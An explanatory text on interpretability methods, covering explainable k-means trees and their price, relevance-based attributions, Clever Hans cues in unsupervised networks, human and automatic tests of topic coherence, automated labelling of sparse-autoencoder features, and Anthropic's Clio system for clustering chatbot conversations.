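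How severely a label score tests a claim also depends on the claim. The score is a fairly severe test of whether a label fits a feature's activity, because labels for the noise control scored close to chance. But random networks score about as well, so it is a poor test of whether a large network learned the feature. High entropy alone is no better, because noise has it too. A feature with both a high label score and high entropy is harder to attribute to noise or a random network, because typically noise gets low label scores and random networks produce features with low entropy.

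## Explaining a group by the measurements that define it

A doctor may want to know why a patient is in group 3, even if the grouping comes back every time an analyst repeats the work and passes a null test. With k-means, the complete answer is that the patient's numbers are closer to the third centre than to any other, by a distance that combines every measurement in the table. If there are 200 measurements, that answer is no use to the doctor. *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) points out that a person can't easily work out even which group an item belongs to.

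Researchers can give a shorter answer by replacing the grouping with a similar one defined by a few simple questions, or by keeping the grouping and calculating how much each measurement contributed to an item's place in it.

### A tree with one leaf per group

A threshold tree is a decision tree whose questions each compare one measurement with a fixed number. Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed describing $k$ groups by a threshold tree with one leaf for each group. Anyone can then place an item in a group by answering at most $k-1$ questions, however many measurements there are.

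Their algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization, builds the tree from an existing grouping:

1. Run k-means, and record the centres and each item's group.
2. Consider every cut on a single measurement that leaves at least one centre on each side. Count its mistakes, which are the items it separates from their own centre.
3. Make the cut with the fewest mistakes, and set the misplaced items aside so that later cuts ignore them.
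4. Repeat on each side that still contains more than one centre.

Take ten items with two measurements each, $x$ and $y$. The best grouping into three is:

| Group | Items | Centre | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0), (1,1), (3,0), (0,3) | (1,1) | 12 |
| B | (5,5), (4,4), (2,5), (5,2) | (4,4) | 12 |
| C | (12,2), (12,4) | (12,3) | 2 |

The cut at $x = 8$ separates C from the rest without a mistake, so the algorithm makes it first. No cut separates A from B perfectly, because the two groups overlap on both measurements. Cutting at $x = 2$ misplaces (3,0) and (2,5), but cutting at $x = 1$ misplaces only (3,0). The finished tree assigns an item to C if $x$ is above 8, to A if $x$ is at most 1, and to B otherwise. Moving (3,0) to B raises the total cost from 26 to about 32.9.

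Cuts at $x = 3$, $y = 1$ and $y = 3$ also misplace one item each, and all four trees score equally well. So one analyst might report that $x$ distinguishes A from B, and another that $y$ does, although they are explaining the same grouping.

An analyst could instead treat the groups as correct labels and train an ordinary decision tree on them. Dasgupta and colleagues show that this can produce very poor groups. In their example, two groups of 500 items sit side by side, and a third group has two items, one far above each large group. Standard methods first cut between the large groups because that sorts the most items, but this cut also separates the two distant items. With only three leaves, at least one distant item must then share a leaf with items from a large group. The resulting error grows without limit as the distant pair moves further away.

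### The price of explainability

For a single data set, the price of explainability is the cost of the best tree divided by the cost of the best unrestricted grouping. For the ten items it is 32.9/26, or about 1.27. Theorists study the worst case, which *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) defines as the maximum of this ratio over all data sets:

$$\mathrm{Price}(k) = \max_{\text{data sets}} \frac{\text{cost of the best tree with } k \text{ leaves}}{\text{cost of the best grouping into } k \text{ groups}}$$

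A few misplaced items can make a grouping much worse. Suppose that 2,000 items have 1,000 measurements each. In one half, each item has the value 1 on every measurement except one, where it has 0, and that measurement is different for each item. The other half is the same with −1 in place of 1. The two groups are very distinct, but on every measurement each group has one item with the value 0, so any cut on a single measurement misplaces at least one item. That item is so far from its new group that it roughly triples the total squared distance between items and the centers of their groups.

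Dasgupta and colleagues proved that one cut can always produce two groups whose k-means cost is at most four times the lowest possible. They also studied k-medians, which uses medians as centres and adds up unsquared distances along each measurement. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) later narrowed the bounds for larger numbers of groups. In the table, "order $k$" means proportional to $k$.

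| Worst-case price | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, many measurements (2020) | about 2 | between about 3 and 4 |
| $k$ groups (2020) | between order $\log k$ and order $k$ | between order $\log k$ and order $k^2$ |
| $k$ groups (2023) | about $\ln k$ | between order $k$ and order $k \ln\ln k$ |

Gupta and colleagues obtained the k-medians result with a method that simply makes random cuts. It picks each cut with equal probability from all those that separate at least two centres, and it stops when every centre has its own leaf. On average, its cost is at most

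$$1 + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

times the cost of the original grouping, which is about 3.8 times for ten groups. In the worst case this beats the careful counting of mistakes, which takes no account of how far each misplaced item ends up from its new group.

It is not yet known exactly how much explainability can worsen a k-means clustering, but on some data sets any single cut raises the k-means objective by a factor of order $k$. The factor can be even larger for other aims. *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems* (2021) considers groupings that make the smallest gap between groups as wide as possible, and finds that the factor then grows with the number of items.

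A tree can have a low price and still describe a different grouping from the original. After rescaling, the four fish from earlier could be paired by length or by weight at the same cost, so a tree that paired them by weight would have a price of 1 even if the program had paired them by length. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) describes a more direct measure, which is how often the tree assigns an item to its original group.

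### How well trees match real groupings

In *SpEx*, Argov and Wagner (2025) measured this agreement on real data. They grouped the items with k-means and other methods, fitted trees with as many leaves as groups, and compared each tree with the grouping it was meant to explain. The table gives the adjusted Rand index for the k-means groupings. EMN is a refinement of the mistake-counting method, SpEx is Argov and Wagner's method, and CART is an ordinary decision tree.

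| Data | Items | Measurements | EMN | SpEx | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Iris flowers | 150 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Dry beans | 13,611 | 16 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 512 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 512 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Newsgroup messages | 11,314 | 768 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

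The trees work fairly well on the small tables but poorly on images and text, where ordinary decision trees nearly always fail. The measurements for images and text are numbers that a neural network calculated from them. Even a tree that matched the grouping perfectly would explain little if it split the data by whether number 214 is above 0.3, because people wouldn't know what that number means.

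A tree can also make a grouping look better than it is. For the breast cancer data, Argov and Wagner used a variant of k-means that allows curved boundaries, and its groups hardly matched the known classes, with an index of 0.12. The SpEx tree for this grouping matched the classes at 0.41 but matched the grouping itself at only 0.51. Someone who saw only the tree would have thought the original program had found the classes much better than it had.

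Larger trees can match a grouping more closely. Argov and Wagner also report that trees whose questions combine several measurements can reproduce any k-means grouping exactly, but are less simple. Readers may find even small trees unsatisfying. In a user study with 36 ratings, *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) found an average score of 3.42 for decision trees and 5.92 for its own method.

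### Giving credit to the measurements

The alternative is to leave the grouping alone and divide the credit for each assignment among the measurements. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, do this by rewriting k-means as a neural network, because good methods of dividing credit already exist for such networks. For an item $x$ in group $c$, they compare the distance to each rival centre $\mu_k$ with the distance to its own centre $\mu_c$:

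$$h_k = \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu_c \rVert^2 = 2(\mu_c - \mu_k)^{\top} x + \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$$

The squares of the measurements cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant. That is what one layer of a neural network calculates. A second layer takes the smallest of these values,

$$f_c = \min_{k \neq c} h_k$$

which is positive exactly when $x$ is closer to its own centre than to any other. (The paper uses a smooth version of the minimum.) The network needs no training and gives the same groups as k-means.

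Layer-wise relevance propagation then passes the score $f_c$ backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. The smooth minimum sends most of the score to the nearest rival group, and the weighted sum divides that share among the measurements.

For the item (3,0), which k-means put in A, the comparison with B gives $17 - 5 = 12$ and the comparison with C gives $90 - 5 = 85$. B is therefore the rival that matters. The score of 12 splits into

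$$\underbrace{(3-4)^2 - (3-1)^2}_{x:\ -3} \;+\; \underbrace{(0-4)^2 - (0-1)^2}_{y:\ +15}$$

The item is in A because of its low $y$, and its $x$ counts slightly against A. The tree separated A from B by $x$ alone, so it misplaced the item.

The credit each measurement gets depends on the point with which the item is compared. The split above uses the midpoint between the two centres. The simplest rule in the paper uses zero, which gives −18 to $x$, nothing to $y$ and 30 to the constant. Both splits add up to 12, but only the first identifies $y$ as the reason.

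To test the method, Kauffmann and colleagues replaced the pixels of handwritten digits in order of the credit it gave them and recorded how fast the score fell. The score fell faster than with two simple methods and more slowly than with two that needed more computation, though the test favoured the latter two because they shared its reference point. Many of the highlighted pixels made sense. For a "3", for example, the important ones were in two empty areas on the left that would turn it into an "8" if filled in.

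They also clustered newsgroup messages, and the groups matched the actual newsgroups poorly, with a purity of 45 per cent. But the method highlighted "evidence" and words such as "court" and "warrant" in two messages that came from different newsgroups and were in the same group. The group evidently reflected a shared subject, which the comparison with newsgroups had not shown.

*Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) applies the same procedure to states of the stock market. It notes that each rewritten network only distinguishes one group from the rest, so ten groups require ten networks.

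### Representations without classes

Most methods of assigning credit need a single number to explain, such as a classifier's probability for "cat". Many unsupervised networks return a long row of numbers instead, called a representation, and nobody knows what the individual numbers mean. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, solve this by combining the row into one number. If $f(x)$ is the representation of item $x$, they define

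$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle$$

The function $g_x(\tilde{x})$ multiplies the representations $f(x)$ and $f(\tilde{x})$ entry by entry and adds up the results. The approach holds $f(x)$ fixed, treats $\tilde{x}$ as the input, and applies an existing method to $g_x$ at $\tilde{x} = x$. Larger entries of $f(x)$ therefore count for more, and entries that are zero contribute nothing.

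Suppose a network turns the measurements $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(2x_1, x_2)$. The item (1,3) becomes (2,3), so $g_x(\tilde{x}) = 4\tilde{x}_1 + 3\tilde{x}_2$. At the item itself, the first measurement contributes 4 and the second contributes 9. The total, 13, is the squared length of the representation. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the credits always add up in this way, apart from a constant baseline, if the original method is linear and its credits for single outputs add up in the same way.

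They also examined networks designed to give disentangled representations, which separate the factors behind the data. When they assigned credit for individual numbers in these representations, how easy the results were to interpret seemed unrelated to how well the network had separated the factors.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression. Researchers use the horse's name for any model that gets the right answer from an irrelevant cue.

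*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looks for such cues in networks trained without class labels. It uses BiLRP, a form of relevance propagation that divides the similarity between two images among pairs of patches, one from each image.

Their medical example used PubMedCLIP, a network trained to match medical images with their captions. The team combined 2,597 chest X-rays taken before the COVID-19 pandemic, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 535 from a newer public collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. A classifier that used PubMedCLIP's representations was right 88.6 per cent of the time. It made no mistakes on the NIH images but was right on only 75.2 per cent of the GitHub images, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the GitHub patients who did not have it.

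BiLRP showed that the network represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because of text printed on the images. The representations also clustered more by source than by disease. The 40 per cent figure is rough because the test set contained only 25 GitHub images without COVID-19. The training data may also be partly responsible, because nearly all the images without COVID-19 came from the NIH, which would make any classifier more likely to learn to recognise the source.

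The team then tested general image networks on eight kinds of truck. CLIP, from which PubMedCLIP derives, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a logo in the corner. Adding such a logo to all 400 test pictures lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent, and more than half of its errors were now other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. The logo hardly affected SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn by matching altered copies of the same picture.

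To repair CLIP, the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. Removing five brought accuracy on the pictures with logos back to 85.0 per cent without harming accuracy on the originals. But removing 20 lowered accuracy on both sets to 81.2 per cent.

BarlowTwins and SimCLR used the people holding the fish as a cue when classifying 16 kinds of fish. On pictures containing people, reweighted so that a person's presence no longer helped to identify the fish, accuracy fell from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent for BarlowTwins and from 82.2 to 78.6 per cent for SimCLR. However, every network tested also scored below its original accuracy on pictures without people, and only BarlowTwins did clearly worse on pictures with people than on those without. The types of error are better evidence that SimCLR relied on people. Over 70 per cent of each network's mistakes assigned a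 fish to one of the six kinds that people most often hold in photographs, compared with 55 per cent for a network trained with labels.

The last example concerned factory inspection, where a program learns from images of good products and flags anything unusual. The researchers chose five products on which a simple detector, D2Neighbors, worked well. Its scores came partly from fine detail unrelated to defects, such as wood grain and toothbrush bristles. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the images, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. According to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, reducing noise can make such a detector treat every item as normal. Blurring all images before training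 and use fixed the problem.

| Task | Model | Original data | After the change | After the change, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, logo added | CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| Fish, people present | BarlowTwins | 83.1% | 75.6% | none reported |
| COVID-19, GitHub images only | PubMedCLIP | 88.6% | 75.2% | none reported |
| Defects, smoother images | D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
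| Defects, smoother images | PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The defect scores are F1 scores, which fall with both missed defects and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect detector. PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector, so the problem isn't limited to simple detectors.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these cues come more from how the networks learn than from flaws in the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture often helps. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match two crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is often enough to match them. The networks differ on the same truck pictures, which supports this explanation.

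### Why a stable grouping can hide a cue

Repeating an analysis does not expose a cue that is present every time. Suppose an analyst clusters X-rays by two measurements. A printed tag adds 10 to one, and disease adds 2 to the other. With two groups, k-means will separate the scans by tag in nearly every random sample and from nearly every starting point. The held-out test will also succeed, because the held-out scans carry the same tags. The tag makes the groups more stable because it is either present or absent, while signs of disease vary from patient to patient.

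Null tests don't help either, because the scans really do form two groups with a wide gap between them. The gap statistic and selective inference would both correctly report a difference. To find out that the difference has nothing to do with disease, someone has to make the tags independent of disease, for instance by covering them or adding one to every scan. Attribution can suggest which part of the image to change. In the X-ray study, it highlighted the text without using any record of which hospital had supplied each image.

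Someone then has to work out what the highlighted inputs have in common. That is easy for the printed tag, which is clearly not a symptom. If the highlighted pixels had been in the lungs, the method would not have shown whether the network was responding to infection, the patient's age or the make of scanner. Words are easier to interpret than pixels, but "evidence", "court" and "warrant" could belong to a group about criminal trials, gun laws or police searches, and the credit given to each word does not show which.

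## Putting groups and features into words, and testing the words

A historian who finds a topic with the words "evidence", "court" and "warrant" might name it "criminal trials", and readers will then remember the name and forget the words. The name is a claim about the topic, which people can test by checking whether other readers see the same theme in the words, or by using the name to predict which articles contain the topic. Researchers also label the features of sparse autoencoders and test the labels in similar ways, but language models write most of those labels and run most of the tests.

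### Word intrusion

Some topics shouldn't be named, because their words have nothing in common. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised a test for this called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words in a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in this topic but probable in another. Then they shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong.

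In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people quickly pick out "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess, and will be right about one time in six. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, the word added from outside the topic. One topic from the *New York Times* contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put that word in the topic.

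A companion test, topic intrusion, checks the topics that a model assigns to each document. People read the title and opening of a document, see four topics, and try to pick out the one to which the model gives only a small share of the document. The other three have large shares. People agreed with the model about the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but often disagreed about the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

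Chang and colleagues used both tests on three kinds of topic model, fitted to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Researchers had usually judged such models by the probability they gave to the words in documents kept out of training. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually scored best on that measure. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave the average unseen word a probability about 4 per cent higher than the standard model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). But people had the most trouble finding the intruders in its topics, and models with better statistical fit generally had lower word-intrusion scores.

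The design of the word intrusion test may partly explain why the correlated model did worse on it. If a model has two closely related topics, an intruding word taken from one can seem to belong to the other. This problem affects topic intrusion less, because the intruding topic has only a small share in the document, but the correlated model generally did worse on that test too. Chang and colleagues suggest that finer-grained topics are less useful to people, even when they predict words better.

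### Automatic scores that disagree with people

Paying people to look for intruders is slow, so developers began to estimate coherence from word counts. The usual score is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words $v$ and $w$ it is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(v, w) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(v,w)}{P(v)\,P(w)}}{-\log P(v,w)}$$

where $P(v,w)$ is the chance that both words occur in the same short stretch of text, often ten words long, in a large reference collection. Suppose "judge" and "appeal" each occur in 1 stretch in 100, and both occur in 1 stretch in 1,000. They then meet ten times as often as they would by chance, and their score is log 10 divided by log 1,000, or 0.33. Words that never occur apart score 1, and unrelated words score 0. A topic's score combines the scores for all pairs of its top words.

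Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, looked at 40 papers that each introduced a neural topic model and claimed it produced more coherent topics than earlier models. None had tested the claim on people. The team then compared LDA with two neural models, with at least 15 people judging each topic. One of the neural models, D-VAE, scored clearly highest on NPMI. In the human tests, D-VAE did better at word intrusion, but LDA did better when people rated how closely the words were related.

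The rank correlation between NPMI and human judgement ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the reference collection. Hoyle and colleagues also found that, even with the best automatic score, people saw no meaningful difference in about a fifth of the cases where the score indicated that one set of topics was better than another.

One reason is that NPMI gives high scores to obscure words that nearly always occur together. A topic of stock-market abbreviations, such as "otc", "qtr" and "9mo", scored a high 0.56 on NPMI, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3. A topic about city government scored only 0.09 on NPMI, yet everyone found its intruder.

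The human test also gave misleading results for some topics. One topic included "bedroom", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker", and another included "condolences", "mourns" and "board_of_directors". Only 23 per cent of people found the intruder in either, when guessing would give 17 per cent. But the topics describe the *New York Times*'s property listings and obituaries well, and anyone who knew the newspaper could have named both. Word intrusion measures whether a topic makes sense to someone who sees only the words, while the people who use topic models usually know the texts.

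Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, recruited ten philosophy students, who did know the subject, to judge topics drawn from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. From nearly 4,000 judgements of six kinds of model, they again found that word intrusion and automatic coherence do not always agree. Word intrusion cannot detect when two coherent topics are nearly the same, so they added a word-mixing task, in which people see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. The answers seemed to follow a simple automatic measure, the number of different words among all the topics' top words divided by the total number of top words.

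Automatic coherence scores are still in use. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026), a study of topics that change over time, reports that the relation between these scores and human judgement varies across models and collections. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) acknowledges these limits but still reports three of the scores because other researchers use them. It adds tests in which a language model rates the words and looks for the intruder.

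A more realistic test would resemble what researchers do with topics. In *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025), each person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic and writes a label. The person then reads seven more documents, rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits the label, and ranks them. A topic does well if these judgements match the topic shares that the model assigned to the documents. On this test, LDA, which dates from 2003, did at least as well as two modern models.

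Hoyle and colleagues also gave the task to language models, and the best were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. This result means less when people disagree with one another, because a language model can then pass for another annotator fairly easily. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people's agreement was 0.71 when they judged how well documents fitted LDA's Wikipedia topics. For summaries of bills in the US Congress, it was between 0.31 and 0.37 for all three kinds of topic model.

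*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) describes topic models built from sparse autoencoder features. It compares two models by having a language model choose which one's topics describe a document better, assuming that a better topic model gives more descriptive topics. The features also need labels, and there are far more features than topics.

### Labelling features automatically

OpenAI researchers set the pattern in 2023 with neurons, which are single numbers in a network's internal activity. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. The procedure has three steps:

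1. Collect passages in which the neuron is active, and record how active it is at each token.
2. Show these to GPT-4, which writes a short label.
3. Give GPT-4 the label and some text without the record, and have it predict the neuron's activity at each token. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the label's score.

Just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3 per cent, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly and that people still wrote better labels than GPT-4.

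Neurons are hard to label partly because many respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that labels for features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons. They recorded each feature's activity over ten million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with the tokens that activated the feature marked, and had it write a label. They estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200.

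Testing the labels takes much more computation, especially by simulation, which requires a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues therefore introduced tests that need less computation and treat a label as a rule for sorting passages. Detection uses a language model to predict from the label whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. Fuzzing marks some tokens in a passage and uses the model to predict whether they fit the label. The embedding test turns the label and the passages into rows of numbers and checks whether the label is closer to passages where the feature is active than to passages where it is inactive. To compare the tests with human opinion, the team had people rate how well 81 labels described the passages.

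| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

The costs of the first three assume that Llama 70B does the scoring. At the same prices, labelling the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $6,800, and detection scores would cost about $200,000. Prices vary a good deal with the model and the number of examples. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, estimated that labelling and testing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelling 540 features cost about $5 and testing them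 cost about $45.

The choice of example passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues showed the model only the passages where a feature was most active, the labels described those passages well but tended to be too narrow, missing many passages where the feature was weakly active. When the team sampled passages from every level of activity, the labels covered more but could become too vague to mean much. A researcher who tests labels only on passages where the feature is most active won't notice that they are too narrow.

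### What a high score can hide

Developers often compare types of autoencoder by the average score of their labels. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked whether the scores are steady enough for such comparisons. They varied the text collection, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the labels, and the wording of the labels. Together these choices always affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. The random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent.

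Average scores hide how much the ranking of individual features can change between samples. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but the ten highest-scoring features on one sample of passages overlapped with the ten highest on another no more than expected by chance. Anyone who selects the "most interpretable" features for further study may therefore be choosing largely at random.

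Detection was the steadiest test and fuzzing was unreliable throughout, although Paulo and colleagues had found fuzzing closest to human opinion. Both findings can be true, because a test can follow people's opinions across 81 features in a single set-up and still score a feature differently when somebody rewords its label, as fuzzing did.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found another weakness of fuzzing in tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features. In each test, the passages where the feature is inactive all carry the same number of marks, usually more than the active passages carry. For GPT-2, inactive passages averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and the text and answers "inactive" whenever the number of marks equals the number used for inactive passages.

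The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active passages that a test correctly accepts and the share of inactive passages that it correctly rejects. Chen's rule requires the number of marks on inactive passages, but a version that works without that number scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

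A score of 0.84 on these tests therefore doesn't prove that the label is good. The language models probably weren't counting marks, since the one that Chen retested scored the same without the cue. Labels also carry real information. On passages cut at random points, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the feature's activity when it used the real label, and 0.013 when it used a shuffled one. Chen does not show that published rankings of features are wrong, but recommends reporting each score beside the best score that a rule can get without the label. Heap and colleagues' tests of random networks are a reason to make a similar comparison.

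### A good label for a rare feature

Even a correctly measured balanced accuracy can mislead when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature that responds only to the names of Welsh villages is labelled "place names". A scorer using this label accepts 90 per cent of the passages where the feature is active and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of the rest. The balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2, or 85 per cent, which most researchers would consider good.

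Now suppose the feature is active in 1 passage in 10,000. Among ten million passages, it is active in 1,000, and the scorer accepts 900 of them. It also accepts 20 per cent of the 9,999,000 others, which is 1,999,800. The share of accepted passages that are real cases is

$$\frac{900}{900 + 1{,}999{,}800} \approx 0.00045$$

or about 1 in 2,200. Nearly everything that fits the label has nothing to do with the feature.

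These numbers are realistic. Paulo and colleagues say that a feature is active in less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant passages, yet they scored each label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that overly broad labels create an illusion of understanding, and that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

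The scorer could wrongly accept only 9 in every 100,000 inactive passages if half of the accepted passages were to be real cases. A test with 100 inactive passages is too small to establish such a low rate. Even if the scorer made no mistakes on them, its true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 3 per cent, and then only about 1 accepted passage in 330 would be a real case. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below 9 in 100,000, researchers would need to test about 33,000 inactive passages and find no mistakes.

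Whether this matters depends on what the label is for. Researchers can compute a feature's activity directly, so they don't need the label to find the passages. When the feature is active in a passage, the label "place names" will be true nine times out of ten, though vague. But the label can mislead people into expecting the feature to be active whenever a place name appears, or into thinking that switching it off will stop the network from recognising place names in general.

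### Labels that fail when somebody intervenes

Switching a feature off or turning it up tests whether it affects the network's output, which predicting its activity doesn't. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies an observational test and an intervention test to GPT-4's labels for neurons. The observational test uses the literal meaning of the label, so a neuron labelled "years" should be active on every text that mentions a year and on no others. The intervention test checks whether the neuron has the causal role its label implies. For example, researchers might record the neuron's value on a sentence about 1996, insert that value while the network processes a sentence about 1984, and see whether the output changes to match.

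Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates on the observational test. On the intervention test, the neurons had little or none of the causal effect their labels described.

OpenAI had explained why a label could predict a neuron's activity well and still be wrong about what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause later parts of the network to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" would score highly in either case. The label might also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes only a correlation.

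Paulo and colleagues looked at features that are easier to describe by their effects. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B had no simple description in terms of the text that activated it, and its detection score was only 0.6. But when the team turned it up, the model produced words to do with reputation. To score labels for such effects, they generated text from the same prompts with and without the intervention, and measured how much more probable the label $z$ seemed to another language model after reading the altered text:

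$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

If the scoring model gives the label "reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after ordinary text and 1 in 100 after altered text, then $S$ is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Researchers have to compare features at the same strength of intervention, because a strong enough intervention can make a model produce much the same output whatever the prompt. Such output is easy to describe whichever feature they chose.

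Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A feature whose input-based label scores poorly may therefore still be meaningful, but need a label that describes its effects. Nor does a good score show that researchers can use the feature to steer the model. Jedryszek and Crook's low success rates in steering a model with individual features are consistent with this.

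All these labels are guesses based on passages that activate a feature or text that the feature influences. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the feature's direction to a language model's internal activity and trains the model's later layers to describe the feature in words. The trained system can label features it was not trained on, including those from separately trained dictionaries, without anyone collecting passages for each one. Its descriptions can still be too broad or too narrow, so they need the same tests.

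### Clio and the conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic uses automatic labels to study conversations with its chatbot Claude, which are too numerous and too private for people to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how its system works:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, summarises what the user wanted in each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. A program turns each summary into a row of numbers, and k-means groups the rows, sometimes into thousands of clusters.
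3. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a description.
4. The same model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from a few broad categories down to narrow ones.

In ordinary use, the system also drops clusters with too few users and removes any description that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. They used the system on a million conversations, which would take one person about eight working years to read at a minute each.

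To test it, reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and found that 96 per cent of the summaries were accurate. Most of the errors were in summaries of long conversations on several subjects, which left out some of the subjects. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments to clusters and found that about 3 per cent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Titles were accurate for 99 per cent of clusters of ordinary conversations and 96 per cent of clusters of conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged.

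The team then tested Clio on conversations whose subjects were already known. Claude wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 subjects, and Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right subject, compared with 5 per cent expected from random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it assigned 84 per cent correctly. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to overlapping subjects and partly to Claude's evasiveness when writing and summarising such conversations.

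The 94 per cent figure comes from a test in which Clio formed its own small clusters but only had to match each one to one of 20 subjects that the team supplied. When Clio had to devise the broad categories too, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Claude also wrote the test conversations to order, each on a single subject, which probably made them easier for Claude to summarise than real ones.

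An accurate title doesn't show that a cluster is a separate kind of conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum and say k-means works well for marking out neighbourhoods in it.

Anthropic treats the results as leads for people to follow up. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them. Clio is much less useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations. It also cannot prove that some kind of misuse is absent.

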